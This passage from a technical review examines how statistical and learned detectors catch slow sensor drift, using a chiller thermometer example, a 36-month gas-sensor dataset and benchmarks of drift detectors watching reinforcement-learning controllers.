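| Adversarial validation | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0% | 46% |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0% | 0% |

The population stability index (PSI) raised an alarm every day at a batch size of 50 because its usual limit of 0.2 does not change with batch size. With ten bins, chance alone gives an average PSI of about 9/m for a batch of m rows, or 0.18 at m = 50, and any one of the 14 features could exceed the limit and trigger an alarm. With batches of 300 rows or more, PSI raised no false alarms.

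Age in this data set has a standard deviation of about 13.6 years, so the smallest shift is about 0.37σ over ten days, or 0.037σ a day. That is close to the thermometer's 0.025σ a day, though somewhat faster. The KS test first detected the shift after 7.4 days on average, when the offset was roughly 0.27σ. This fits the calculation above, in which the test has an even chance of detecting an offset of 0.24σ with 200 readings. MMD missed even a shift of 1.5σ. It compared all 14 features together with a default similarity function, and the 13 unchanged features probably masked the one that moved, as the 49 healthy sensors did in the hand calculation.

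The study's results on the Bonferroni correction are less trustworthy. According to the text, the correction cut false alarms substantially, but the detailed results are identical with and without it. The KS alarm counts are also too low for the stated settings. Fourteen uncorrected tests at 5% should raise an alarm on about half of all days, and even one test should raise an alarm on 1.5 days in 30 on average. Perhaps the software applied a correction in both cases.

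Some detectors have a minimum detectable shift that no batch size can lower. Singh's adversarial detector raised an alarm when its classifier reached an AUROC of 0.6. For one normally distributed feature, that requires an offset of 0.36σ even with unlimited data. DataEval's detector for autoencoder errors counts at most 75 samples, so the average error must rise by about 0.2 standard deviations to raise an alarm. Its designers set this limit to stop large batches from raising alarms over trivial differences, but a slow drift also looks trivial for its first week or so.

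All these tests also assume that readings within a window are independent. With the correlation used for the CUSUM charts, a daily average varies about six times as much as that assumption implies, so a test at the 5% level would raise a false alarm on about three days in four when the thermometer is healthy. If the engineer widens the limits to allow one false alarm a year, the median first alarm comes about 25 days into the drift. The CUSUM on the same daily averages took about 19 days and raised fewer than half as many false alarms.

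### What a test on inputs leaves out

In machine learning, X stands for a model's input and Y for the true answer. Covariate shift is a change in only P(X), the distribution of inputs, and concept drift is a change in only P(Y|X), the distribution of answers for a given input. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses these standard names.

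A drifting sensor usually changes both P(X) and P(Y|X). In the thermometer example, X is the reading and Y is the chiller's power draw. An upward drift of 1°F moves the readings from around 42°F to around 43°F, which changes P(X). It also changes P(Y|X), because when the thermometer reads 43°F, the water is now at 42°F and the chiller draws 3 kW more than it used to at that reading. The change in P(Y|X) makes the model wrong, but a KS test on the readings can detect only the change in P(X).

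If a feedback loop holds the reading at its target, only the second change remains, and any two-sample test on that thermometer's readings will flag drift no more often than its false-alarm rate, whatever the window. The gap between metered and predicted power still shifts, as in the hand calculation, and a KS test on that gap would detect the shift in about seven independent readings. But that test uses metered power, which is Y, so it no longer tests the inputs alone.

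False alarms are just as common as missed drift. In a warm week, the readings of an accurate thermometer may rise by 1σ and trigger the same alarm as a 1σ drift, although the model still predicts correctly. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) calls such changes benign and argues that alarms should depend more on whether a shift is harmful than on what kind of shift it is. The paper also illustrates how poorly appearance predicts harm. Of several distortions applied to images of handwritten digits, only moving the digit sideways consistently harmed the network, though it is arguably the mildest to a human eye.

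Gower-Winter and colleagues add that, on real data, people rarely know when a change happened, so they can't check whether an alarm was correct. Retraining on recent data often helps whether or not the detector works, so better predictions after an alarm and retraining don't show that it worked, though researchers often count them as evidence. On 11 real or partly real data streams, ordinary models that ignored drift often did better than models with detectors.

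### Whether a detector can be learned at all

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied when an algorithm can learn to recognise unfamiliar inputs from normal data alone. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, given enough normal data, can get arbitrarily close to the best possible rule, whichever of the allowed kinds of unfamiliar data later appears. They found a condition that every learnable case must meet and proved that several cases fail it.

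The longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), sets out the condition. If α is the share of unfamiliar inputs, the lowest possible error on the mixture must equal (1 − α) times the lowest error on normal data alone plus α times the lowest error on unfamiliar data alone. The lowest error on each kind of data alone can be zero, since a rule that never alarms is perfect on normal data and a rule that always alarms is perfect on unfamiliar data. But the error on the mixture can be zero only if the two kinds of data don't overlap.

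A thermometer that has drifted upward by 1σ fails the condition, which requires the best rule to make no errors. If half of the readings come from the drifted state, the best rule raises an alarm above 0.5σ and is wrong 31% of the time. The best rule also depends on α, the fraction of readings from the drifted state, which can't be determined from the normal data. If only one reading in a thousand came from the drifted state, the best rule would raise an alarm only above 7.4σ, which in practice means never.

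Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They prove that detection is learnable if unfamiliar data always lie at least some fixed distance from normal data, although the amount of data needed may depend on the case. Photographs of a new kind of object may meet this condition, but a slow drift can't, because it starts at an offset of zero. They also note that detection can be learnable even where the two kinds of data overlap, if the learner knows α. For the thermometer, the learned rule would be wrong 31% of the time.

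These theorems concern rules that judge one input at a time. Averaging over a long window reduces the overlap, and a drift of known form and direction is even easier to detect. The theorems therefore rule out a universal detector that needs only normal data, but not drift detection in general. Fang and colleagues conclude that different situations need different algorithms.

### Betting on the data, with and without true answers

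One family of sequential tests works like betting against the claim that nothing has changed. The bettor starts with one unit of money and stakes some of it on each new sample, at odds that are fair if the claim is true. In that case, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%, so an alarm raised at that level is valid however often the engineer checks.

Conformal test martingales apply this idea to unlabeled inputs. They test exchangeability, the assumption that the samples were equally likely to arrive in any order. Dolin and colleagues call that assumption fragile in hospitals, and it is just as doubtful in a plant. Each temperature resembles the previous one, so the test would raise a false alarm even when the thermometer is healthy.

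Podkopaev and Ramdas test the model's errors. An engineer chooses a loss with a maximum value and uses held-out normal data to compute an upper confidence limit on its average. During operation, the test updates a lower confidence limit on the average loss so far, designed to remain valid at every moment. It raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ, which the engineer also chooses. The betting version of the lower limit assumes a constant average loss, so it isn't valid under drift. For that case, Podkopaev and Ramdas use another bound that allows the average to change but still requires independent samples.

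For the thermometer, suppose a prediction counts as wrong if it misses the metered power by more than 4 kW. That happens on 4.6% of samples from a healthy sensor. With a tolerance of five percentage points, the error rate becomes unacceptable at 9.6%. A drift of 0.025σ a day produces that rate on day 18, at an offset of 0.45σ. But the test uses the average error rate since monitoring began, which includes the early days, when the rate was lower. Even if monitoring starts with the drift, the average doesn't pass 9.6% until about day 31, when the offset is 0.77σ, and the two confidence limits delay detection further. Starting a new test at regular intervals shortens the delay but raises the number of false alarms.

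A detector for changes in P(Y|X) also needs the true values of Y, which may arrive late. *What Changed?* (2026) tested such a detector with different delays. The detector raised an alarm after 1,300 samples with no delay, after 2,300 with a delay of 1,000 samples, and after 3,300 with a delay of 2,000. The delays did not affect detection of input shift. At one reading every five minutes, 1,000 samples take about three and a half days. If the true values come only from a yearly calibration, the delay can be up to a year.

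A power prediction can be checked within minutes against a power meter, which is a separate instrument from the thermometer the controller takes as input. Many learned controllers also predict that thermometer's next reading. If the thermometer reads 1°F too high, both the prediction and the reading used to check it will be about 1°F too high, so the prediction error stays small however far the thermometer drifts.

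## Gas sensors recorded for 36 months

For *Chemical gas sensor drift compensation using classifier ensembles*, Vergara, Vembu and colleagues (2012) exposed the same 16 gas sensors to six gases over 36 months and published the measurements. The data contain real drift, whereas most of the earlier examples used numbers chosen for a calculation or offsets that a researcher added to a record. Other groups have since used the data to test whether a model's uncertainty rises as its sensors drift.

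### Sixteen sensors in a chamber

Each sensor contains a heated metal-oxide film whose conductance changes as gas molecules settle on it. *Chemical gas sensor array dataset* (Fonollosa, Rodríguez-Luján and Huerta, 2015) describes an array with four copies each of four commercial sensor types in a 60-millilitre chamber. For each measurement, a computer passed clean dry air over the sensors for 50 seconds, added one gas at a chosen concentration for 100 seconds, and flushed the chamber with clean air for 200 seconds. The gases (ammonia, acetaldehyde, acetone, ethylene, ethanol and toluene) came in random order.

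Two numbers describe the height of each sensor's response and six describe how quickly it rises and decays, so the 16 sensors give 128 inputs per measurement. Seven of the eight numbers depend only on differences from the clean-air baseline or between consecutive samples, so a constant offset in a sensor's resistance cancels out of them. The remaining drift is mainly a change in sensitivity, where the same dose of gas produces a larger or smaller response than before.

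The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Gas Sensor Array Drift Dataset* (2012) contains 13,910 measurements in ten batches. The model's task is to identify the gas.

| Batch | Months | Measurements | Of these, toluene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2 | 445 | 74 |
| 2 | 3, 4, 8–10 | 1,244 | 5 |
| 3 | 11–13 | 1,586 | 0 |
| 4 | 14–15 | 161 | 0 |
| 5 | 16 | 197 | 0 |
| 6 | 17–20 | 2,300 | 467 |
| 7 | 21 | 3,613 | 568 |
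| 8 | 22–23 | 294 | 18 |
| 9 | 24, 30 | 470 | 101 |
| 10 | 36 | 3,600 | 600 |

At 350 seconds each, the measurements add up to about 56 days out of three years, so the record consists of short samples with long gaps between them. Schaller, Kruse and colleagues (2025), in *AutoML for Multi-Class Anomaly Compensation of Sensor Drift*, list ageing, poisoning and environmental changes as causes of such drift. The last batch follows five months without data, a gap they describe as deliberate and meant to contaminate the sensors.

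### How far accuracy fell

Jourdan, Sen and colleagues (2021), in *On The Reliability Of Machine Learning Applications In Manufacturing Environments*, trained standard models on a random half of the measurements from months 1 to 10. They tested the models on the other half, which gave a comparison without drift, and then tested the unchanged models on months 11 to 36. The models included a support vector machine, a random forest (many decision trees, each fitted to a different sample of the data), a single neural network and an ensemble of ten networks. Every model's accuracy fell strongly, and it fell further as more time passed after training.

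Similar experiments by other groups show roughly how far performance falls. According to the repository, a classifier gets 98.9% to 100% of the measurements right within any single batch. Schaller and colleagues trained models on batches 1 to 5 and tested them on batches 6 to 10. Their random forest had an F1 score of 0.56 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect), and their support vector machine scored 0.43. When they shuffled all the months together before splitting the data, both scored 0.98. Shuffling lets a model train on a sample of every month's drift, so a high score in such a test is not evidence that the model will cope with future drift.

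Some of the fall may be due to the choice of gases. The first ten months contain only 79 toluene measurements, about half of which went into Jourdan and colleagues' training data, and there are no more until month 17. But Landers (2026), in *Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift*, left toluene out and still got an average accuracy of only 58% over the other five gases in batches 6 to 10, using a neural network trained on batches 1 and 2.

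### Confidence fell less than accuracy

A classifier gives each gas a probability, and its confidence is the highest of these probabilities. Jourdan and colleagues measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy, called the expected calibration error. A model that is 95% confident and right 60% of the time has a gap of 35 percentage points.

The gap was small for every model in the first ten months and widened sharply later. Confidence fell with accuracy for only some models, most clearly for the random forest. The forest's calibration also degraded least, followed by the support vector machine and the ten-network ensemble. Jourdan and colleagues suggest that an ensemble's members overfit to slightly different aspects of the training data, so their predictions diverge more on drifted measurements.

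They concluded that drift makes most models' confidence uninformative, but that the confidence of ensembles such as the random forest "may be used" to estimate current performance, identify drift and trigger retraining. They proposed this without setting an alarm threshold or counting false alarms.

In Landers's results, the standard network had a cross-entropy of 2.15 on the later batches. Cross-entropy is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the true gas, so lower is better. A network that always gave each of the five gases a probability of 20% would score 1.61. The standard network named the right gas 58% of the time, so to score 2.15 it would have to give the true gas a probability of around 1% on a typical wrong answer.

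To see how this can happen, suppose a classifier distinguishes two equally common gases from a single sensor reading. Readings centre on −2σ for gas A and +2σ for gas B, each with a standard deviation of σ. The classifier uses the exact probabilities of the two gases, calculated for the sensor before it drifts. The sensor then drifts upward.

| Drift | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
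| None | 98% | 98% |
| 1σ | 92% | 96% |
| 2σ | 75% | 94% |
| 3σ | 58% | 96% |
| 4σ | 51% | 99% |

Confidence drops by only four points, then rises again. At 2σ, gas A's readings lie on the boundary between the gases, where the classifier is least certain. At 4σ, they lie where gas B's readings used to be, so the classifier labels them as gas B with full confidence. An engineer averaging a few hundred measurements could notice the drop in time, but one who began looking at 4σ would see higher average confidence than on the first day. With 128 inputs, drift is unlikely to carry one gas exactly onto another, which may be why the random forest's confidence was more useful than this example suggests.

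### Connecting uncertainty to an alarm

A follow-up by Winter, Jourdan and colleagues (2023), *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift*, did run a detector. They trained networks on the first 5% of the gas measurements, about 695, and fed the networks' uncertainty on the rest to ADWIN, which looks for two parts of a window with different averages. They measured uncertainty as entropy, which is highest when the network spreads its probability evenly over the gases and can be calculated without knowing the true gas.

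After each alarm, they retrained the network on the first 5% of the data plus the latest 1% (about 139 measurements). The table gives the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and about 0 for guessing.

| Source of uncertainty | No retraining | Retraining after alarms | Number of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.273 | 0.455 | 36 |
| Random dropout (100 passes, with some neurons switched off at random) | 0.256 | 0.460 | 55 |
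| Ensemble of three networks | 0.245 | 0.492 | 50 |
| SWAG (networks drawn from a bell curve fitted to the weights during training) | 0.299 | 0.460 | 52 |
| ASH (a single network with the weaker signals in a late layer removed) | 0.275 | 0.459 | 35 |

The alarms helped with every method. The ensemble did best, but only by about 0.03, and the single network did almost as well as the more elaborate methods. SWAG had by far the best calibration, but this didn't improve its results. This makes sense because ADWIN responds to changes in average uncertainty, and a badly calibrated network's uncertainty can still change.

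Retraining on recent data often helps whatever the timing, so Winter and colleagues also retrained the SWAG network equally often at random or evenly spaced times. Retraining when the alarms fired gave significantly better predictions on the gas data, so uncertainty did carry information about when the model needed retraining. The same check on four insect-recognition streams with artificial drift gave weaker results for slow drift. Retraining on alarms worked better than the alternatives on the abrupt stream but made little difference on the incremental one. Evenly spaced retraining did better on two streams that combined incremental drift with other kinds.

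The alarms were also frequent, one every 240 to 380 measurements. With 55 alarms, retraining could require the true gas for up to 7,600 measurements, more than half of the record. In a plant, each of those measurements would have to be compared with a trusted reference. The number of false alarms is unknown because no part of the record is known to be free of drift. Winter and colleagues set ADWIN's sensitivity parameter separately for each data set, from 0.1 for the gas data to 10⁻²⁰ for a stream of outdoor images. An engineer with a new sensor and no record of past drift would have little basis for choosing this parameter.

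### An uncertainty index that needs the true answer

*Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) proposes an index that sounds similar but works differently. It is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true class. If the probability for the correct gas slips from 0.95 to 0.75, the index rises from 0.05 to 0.25, but the classifier still makes no errors, so a detector that counts errors would not respond yet.

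Their detector splits the recent record at every possible point and compares the index before and after each split. It puts all wrong answers in one bin, divides the right answers among other bins by their index values, and applies a chi-square test to the two sets of counts. Because wrong answers have their own bin, any change in the error rate changes the histogram, but the histogram can also change while the error rate stays the same.

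Lu and colleagues tested the detector with three classifiers, though not on the gas data. Compared with seven older detectors, it led to the highest accuracy in 17 of 24 cases when the classifier kept learning and in 15 of 24 when it retrained only after alarms. The margins were often under a percentage point. The alarm threshold limits the false-alarm rate for each split separately and doesn't correct for trying many splits, so the overall rate is higher than that limit.

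Without the true answer, the nearest substitute for the index is 1 minus the classifier's confidence. The two are equal when the classifier is right but differ when it is wrong, which is the case that matters most. In the two-gas example at a drift of 4σ, a typical gas A measurement has a confidence-based score close to 0 and an index close to 1. Lu and colleagues' index would therefore be useful where a laboratory analyses regular samples, but it can't replace the reference measurement.

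### Sensitivity multiplied by speed

Landers's main subject is how much a fixed model's average loss can vary during its time in service. Let r be the average loss at a given time and T the length of service. Then

variance of r over time ≤ (β²T/π²) · ∫ E‖J(X)Ẋ‖² dt,

where X is the input, Ẋ is its rate of change, J(X) holds how much the model's output changes with each input, and E averages over the possible inputs. The proof has two steps. A known inequality (Wirtinger's) limits the variance to T/π² times the integral of the squared rate at which r changes. That rate depends on how fast the inputs move and how steeply the loss changes along the direction of movement. The constant β links the steepness of the loss to that of the model's output. For a loss that rises in a straight line, the first step overestimates the variance by only 22%.

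Under these assumptions, drift is therefore harmless in a direction the model barely responds to, though the same drift can be harmful for a more sensitive model. But the bound limits how much the loss varies, so a model that is equally bad throughout satisfies it easily. The bound also assumes that the right answer for a given input doesn't change over time, which is usually false when a sensor drifts, as it was for the chiller thermometer. The gas experiment is therefore better evidence for the training method that Landers derives from the bound than for the bound itself.

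The method penalises sensitivity along the directions in which the inputs are likely to drift. Landers estimated these from batches 1 to 5 by removing the effect of the known gas and concentration from each input, then taking the four differences between the averages of consecutive batches. Average accuracy on batches 6 to 10 rose from 58% to 68%, and cross-entropy fell from 2.15 to 1.24. Penalising four random directions left accuracy at 57%, so the early drift gave some indication of the direction of later drift. Adding a weak penalty on all other directions lowered cross-entropy further, to 0.99, with an accuracy of 66%. That model still recognised acetaldehyde very poorly, and a version with a stronger penalty recognised it only 37% of the time.

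Landers also proposes a monitoring score that needs no true answers. It multiplies the squared speed at which the average input moved between two blocks of data by the model's sensitivity in the direction it moved. Landers tested the score on a five-sensor air-quality station in an Italian city and on a city's electricity demand, but not on the gas batches. A rolling average of the score had a modest rank correlation, 0.31 to 0.35, with the squared change in loss in the next block. Because the score compares neighbouring blocks, it is as weak at detecting steady, slow drift as a moving reference window.

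### Correcting the drift

Most work on this data set tries to correct for drift rather than raise an alarm. Vergara and colleagues trained support vector machines at different times and combined them in a weighted ensemble, which they found coped well with the drift and did better than the methods they compared it with. Unlike an ensemble whose disagreement serves as a warning, this kind is meant to correct for drift, and it needs newly labelled data as the sensors change. When Schaller and colleagues trained their version on batches 1 to 5 only, its F1 score on the later batches was 0.29.

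Schaller and colleagues' own method searches automatically for a good combination of models and settings, and it mostly selected random forests. It scored 0.76 on the later batches, compared with 0.60 for the best of the other models. *Unsupervised Attention-Based Multi-Source Domain Adaptation Framework for Drift Compensation* (2024) instead adapts a model to later data that has no gas labels.

The data set is old, and there are few alternatives. Wörner, Eimler and Pein-Hackelbusch (2025), in *Long-term drift behavior in metal oxide gas sensor arrays*, note that some existing drift data sets are outdated or lack experimental detail. They recorded a new one over 12 months with a 62-sensor electronic nose and three substances.

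### Why this is an easier case than a plant

The gas data are probably the strongest evidence that uncertainty detectors can work on real sensor drift, since uncertainty rose for some models and the timing of the rise was useful for retraining. Several features of the experiment made detecting drift easier than it would be for a controller in a plant.

The drift was large. *Assessing Machine Learning Approaches to Address IoT Sensor Drift* (2021), which uses the same data, reports clearly visible differences between the batches when the 128 inputs are projected onto a plot. The long gaps between batches turn gradual drift into steps, which a method like ADWIN detects more easily. A thermometer that drifts by 0.025σ a day and is read every five minutes produces no such steps.

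The drift also affected many inputs at once, as fault 13 did in the Tennessee Eastman plant. A single drifting thermometer moves only one.

Classification also makes drift easier to detect, because gases form separate clusters and a drifting measurement often has to cross a region where the classifier is uncertain before it reaches the wrong cluster. A controller's inputs usually vary continuously, so a drifted value has no such region to cross.

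The researchers also controlled the gas, so they knew that any change in the response to the same dose came from the sensors or their surroundings. Every measurement began with clean air, which gave each sensor a new baseline. An engineer in a running plant can seldom keep the true quantity constant long enough to check its sensors this way.

The classifier had no effect on the gas in the chamber, whereas a controller in a feedback loop can keep a drifting sensor's reading at its normal value.

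## Detectors watching a reinforcement-learning controller

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number (the reward) rating each result, and gradually changes its rule for choosing actions to get more reward. The finished rule, or policy, then chooses an action every time new sensor readings arrive.

A policy's actions change what its sensors measure next, so they can hide a sensor fault, as the chiller's feedback loop did. Suppose a policy is landing a spacecraft, and its horizontal position sensor has drifted until it reads half a metre too far to the right. The policy steers left until the reading is zero, so the craft lands half a metre to the left of the pad's centre, but the log records a perfect landing. A good policy can also hide a fault in the craft itself, such as a weak engine, by correcting for its effects. Some detectors therefore score each reading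 together with the action that came before it.

### Eight detectors and a simulated lander

In OOD-RL-Bench, Mittag and colleagues compared eight detectors on LunarLander, a standard simulated landing task. The policy reads eight numbers: two for position, two for velocity, one each for tilt and rate of turning, and one per leg for ground contact. At every step it fires one of three engines or none. They trained the detectors on 30 normal flights of up to 500 steps. For each of nine faults, they recorded 20 flights in which the fault began at step 166 and lasted for the remaining 334 steps.

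Five of the detectors use familiar scores: Mahalanobis distance, density, autoencoder error, ensemble disagreement and CUSUM. Another estimates how quickly similar flights move apart (the Lyapunov divergence). The window-feature detector computes statistics of recent readings, such as their average, variance, slope and range, and scores how far these are from their values in normal flights.

Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023) introduced the eighth detector, the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. They log each state, the action taken and the state that followed. Five networks, trained on bootstrap resamples of this log, each predict a bell curve for the next state from the current state and action. At every step, the detector draws 200 possible next states from each network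 and computes the squared error of each of the 1,000. The score is the smallest of these errors, because one accurate prediction is enough to count the step as normal.

Haider and colleagues found clear evidence that the action matters for detection. In a cart-pole task, where the policy moves a cart to keep a pole upright, severe disturbances such as a constant push on the pole lowered the reward by only 2% because the policy corrected for them. The states therefore stayed familiar, and a nearest-neighbour detector that used only the states had an AUROC of 0.49, about chance. Adding the action and the next state raised its AUROC to 0.65, while PEDM reached 0.96.

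They also scored the same predictions by how much the predictions varied, a measure close to ensemble disagreement. Its AUROC was 0.49 in the cart-pole task and lower than PEDM's in all four tasks. They suspect that the networks often make the same confident mistake on an abnormal state. Disagreement had scored better in an earlier benchmark by Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where an ensemble reached 0.993 on a cart-pole whose pole was four times the usual length. But that benchmark used only versions of the task in which the policy failed, so its faults were large. On a pendulum task, the ensemble's best result was 0.619.

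### Ranking well and alarming late

The state of a lander changes throughout a flight, so a detector's score can rise with time even if nothing is wrong. To measure this effect, Mittag and colleagues labelled the later part of fault-free flights as faulty. The Lyapunov detector reached an AUROC of 0.81 on these flights. The main results therefore compare each step of a faulty flight with the same step of a fault-free one. With this comparison, the Lyapunov detector's average AUROC over the nine faults dropped from 0.90 to 0.54, while PEDM had the best average, 0.87.

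The table covers six of the faults. The delay is the average number of steps between the start of the fault and the first alarm, and a flight with no alarm counts as 334 steps.

| Fault | Best ranking: AUROC, delay | Fastest alarm: AUROC, delay |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt switch to a new range of readings | Density: 0.997, 0 | Mahalanobis: 0.981, 0 |
| Stuck engine command | Density: 0.919, 45 | Mahalanobis: 0.889, 32 |
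| Sudden change in the dynamics | PEDM: 0.927, 297 | Window features: 0.899, 27 |
| Gradual drift in the dynamics | PEDM: 0.869, 326 | Window features: 0.799, 81 |
| Delayed readings | PEDM: 0.697, 323 | Window features: 0.533, 73 |
| Changed dynamics for one action only | PEDM: 0.636, 334 | CUSUM: 0.470, 146 |

PEDM ranks drifted steps above fault-free ones better than any other detector, but this is of little use for raising alarms. A threshold low enough to catch 95% of the drifted steps would also flag 49% of the fault-free ones. This is close to the 52% that an AUROC of 0.869 would imply if both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width. Under the same assumption, a threshold with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would still catch about 7% of drifted steps, or about 22 alarms in 334 steps.

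With its own threshold, PEDM took 326 steps on average to raise an alarm, and many flights probably ended without one. Its threshold was the highest score on normal data held back from training. A few unusual moments can make that maximum very high. Touchdown is probably one of them, because the leg-contact readings jump from 0 to 1 and the velocities change abruptly.

Haider and colleagues had already run into this problem. If the scores are exchangeable, a new normal score exceeds the largest of n earlier ones with probability 1/(n + 1). With the maximum as the threshold, the amount of held-out data in effect set the false-alarm budget, at about 0.1% for their cart-pole task with 1,000 held-out steps and 0.02% for a running-robot task with 5,000. This threshold gave an F1 score of 0.92 on the cart-pole but only 0.60 on the robot, where a threshold at the average normal score gave 0.83.

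The window-feature detector raised its first alarm 81 steps into the gradual drift, but some of that speed may come from false alarms. Most of the detectors set their thresholds at a high percentile of their normal scores. If this was the 99th, a detector with no information about the fault would alarm after about 96 steps on average, assuming independent steps. On delayed readings, the window-feature detector alarmed after 73 steps with an AUROC close to chance, so false alarms probably account for most of that speed. On the gradual drift, its AUROC was 0.799, so its scores did respond to the fault.

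CUSUM's average AUROC over the nine faults was 0.495, although the method seems suited to gradual change. A lander descends, slows down and comes to rest, so it has no steady normal level from which to measure deviations. The control charts have the same problem with a wandering level, but here the level changes within a few hundred steps.

The abrupt switch was easy to detect because it moved every reading by up to two standard deviations and also widened the scatter. Delayed readings are harder to detect because all their values are ordinary. The benchmark replaces each reading with one from up to ten steps earlier, so the error equals the distance the craft has moved since then and disappears when the craft is at rest. Even PEDM, the best detector for this fault, had a false-alarm rate of 85% when set to catch 95% of the affected steps.

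### A drift that leaves the sensors accurate

The "gradual drift" in OOD-RL-Bench changes how the craft moves. From step 166, the simulator multiplies each step's change in state by a factor that rises steadily from 1 over 200 steps, reaching 2.5 at the highest setting. This imitates mechanical wear, and the sensors measure the changed motion correctly. None of the benchmark's nine faults adds a slowly growing offset to a sensor or freezes one at a plausible value. Its sensor faults are random noise, readings set to zero, readings shuffled in time, delays and the abrupt switch.

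Mittag and colleagues also added these sensor faults to the records after each flight. This lets every detector score the same flight, but the records don't include the policy's reaction to the faults, so they cannot show a fault causing a landing half a metre off-centre.

A short calculation suggests how PEDM would respond to a real sensor drift. Let s be the true state and g(s, a) the change that action a causes in one step. If the reading is too high by b, and this offset grows by r per step, a perfect model of normal flight predicts s + b + g(s + b, a). The next reading is s + g(s, a) + b + r. The prediction error is therefore

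r + g(s, a) − g(s + b, a).

The offset cancels, except where it changes the movement that the model predicts. In free flight, gravity and thrust act the same way wherever the craft is, so an offset in horizontal position doesn't change the predicted movement, and the error is just r, however large b has become. An offset in a velocity sensor is easier to detect, because a reading that is too high makes the model predict more travel in each step than the position sensor records. A frozen position reading also produces an error while the craft is moving, but not once it has landed.

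### Policies that act on a drifting sensor

Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, corrupted the sensors during the run, so the policy acted on the false readings. They used seven simulated tasks, from cart-pole to walking robots. To simulate sensor drift, they added noise to a few sensors and increased it as the run went on. They don't say whether the error keeps the same sign, so this may be closer to growing scatter than to a steady offset.

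The detector is a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier inputs. It predicts future readings and scores how far the real readings differ. When it predicted one step ahead, it did significantly worse on drift than on other sensor faults. Predicting 10 or 20 steps ahead improved the results on drift but made a sensor stuck at zero harder to detect.

The formula for the prediction error partly explains this, because an offset that grows by r per step contributes 20r over 20 steps. In a slow plant, though, 20 steps are far too few for the offset to grow much. At 0.025σ a day, the chiller thermometer would drift by less than 0.002σ in that time.

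Danesh and Fern then fed the scores into a CUSUM to raise alarms. Detection delays averaged about five to seven steps, but roughly 10% of normal time points raised an alarm. A detector that alarmed at random on 10% of steps would take about ten steps on average to raise its first alarm, so the short delays are less impressive than they look. Danesh and Fern consider their detector's false-alarm rate too high for practical use.

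Haider and colleagues ran PEDM on the same tasks. The table compares PEDM's AUROC for drift with its lowest AUROC among the three other sensor faults (random noise, a sensor stuck at zero and a wrong scale factor). The last column shows the reward the policy lost to drift.

| Task | Lowest AUROC, other sensor faults | AUROC, sensor drift | Reward lost to drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 1.00 | 1.00 | None |
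| CartPole | 0.89 | 0.57 | 6% |
| LunarLander | 0.87 | 0.74 | 13% |
| Ant | 0.99 | 0.87 | 4% |
| HalfCheetah | 0.96 | 0.65 | 1% |
| Hopper | 0.95 | 0.77 | 2% |
| Walker2D | 0.93 | 0.63 | 1% |

Drift was the hardest sensor fault to detect in six of the seven tasks. The exception, Acrobot, may reflect a larger fault, because Danesh and Fern's drift setting for it was 25 times the next largest, although the units differ between tasks.

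Haider and colleagues regard missed faults as tolerable when they hardly affect the policy, and they note that drift reduced reward less than the other sensor faults did. This is reasonable for the walking robots but less convincing for LunarLander, where the policy lost 13% of its reward and detection had an AUROC of 0.74. In Acrobot, drift did not reduce reward but was detected perfectly. The size of the harm is also uncertain, because Danesh and Fern reported that drift cut reward by 39% in LunarLander and 34% in Hopper, and Haider and colleagues could not reproduce their results. The runs were short in both studies, whereas a sensor in a plant would go on drifting.

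### Noise that is correlated in time

Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues predicted in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that detectors like PEDM would miss errors that are related from one step to the next. Their example is a smudge on a robot's camera lens, which causes a long run of similar errors. Each step may look almost normal, so a detector that judges one transition at a time has little evidence of the error.

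To test this, they trained policies on readings that already contained random noise. At a random moment in each test run, the noise changed from independent to correlated,

Yₜ = φYₜ₋₁ + εₜ,

where εₜ is new random noise and φ sets how much of the previous error remains. Their illustrations use φ = 0.95. A second version linked each error to the one two steps earlier. They report keeping the size of the noise the same, so that only its order would give the fault away.

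The prediction was mostly correct. On a stream of pure noise, PEDM's AUROC was 0.51 for one-step correlation and 0.50 for two-step. With noise added to the readings in three control tasks, it averaged 0.59. It did well only on a robot arm called Reacher with one-step correlation, scoring 0.81 to 0.87.

Their detector, DEXTER, works on windows of ten readings. For each sensor, it computes hundreds of statistics, including the number of peaks and the correlation between neighbouring readings. An isolation forest then cuts the data at random and counts how many cuts it takes to separate a window from the others. Unusual windows need fewer cuts. DEXTER averages this score over the sensors. Correlated noise changes direction less often than independent noise, and these statistics reflect this. DEXTER scored 0.89 and 0.83 on the pure noise stream, and it did better than the other detectors in 17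 of 18 settings with noisy readings. In Reacher with two-step correlation, however, it scored only 0.60 to 0.63.

Nasvytis and colleagues also accumulated DEXTER's score with a CUSUM, setting the limit so that about 1% of normal runs would raise an alarm. On pure noise, DEXTER with the CUSUM took 20 steps to raise an alarm for one-step correlation and 28 for two-step. PEDM with the same CUSUM was recorded at 200 steps, the value they use when there is no alarm. Charting a detector's score can therefore work where charting the raw readings fails. In Reacher, two statistical methods designed to detect shifts in the average scored about 0.51 and usually raised an alarm within the first few steps of a run.

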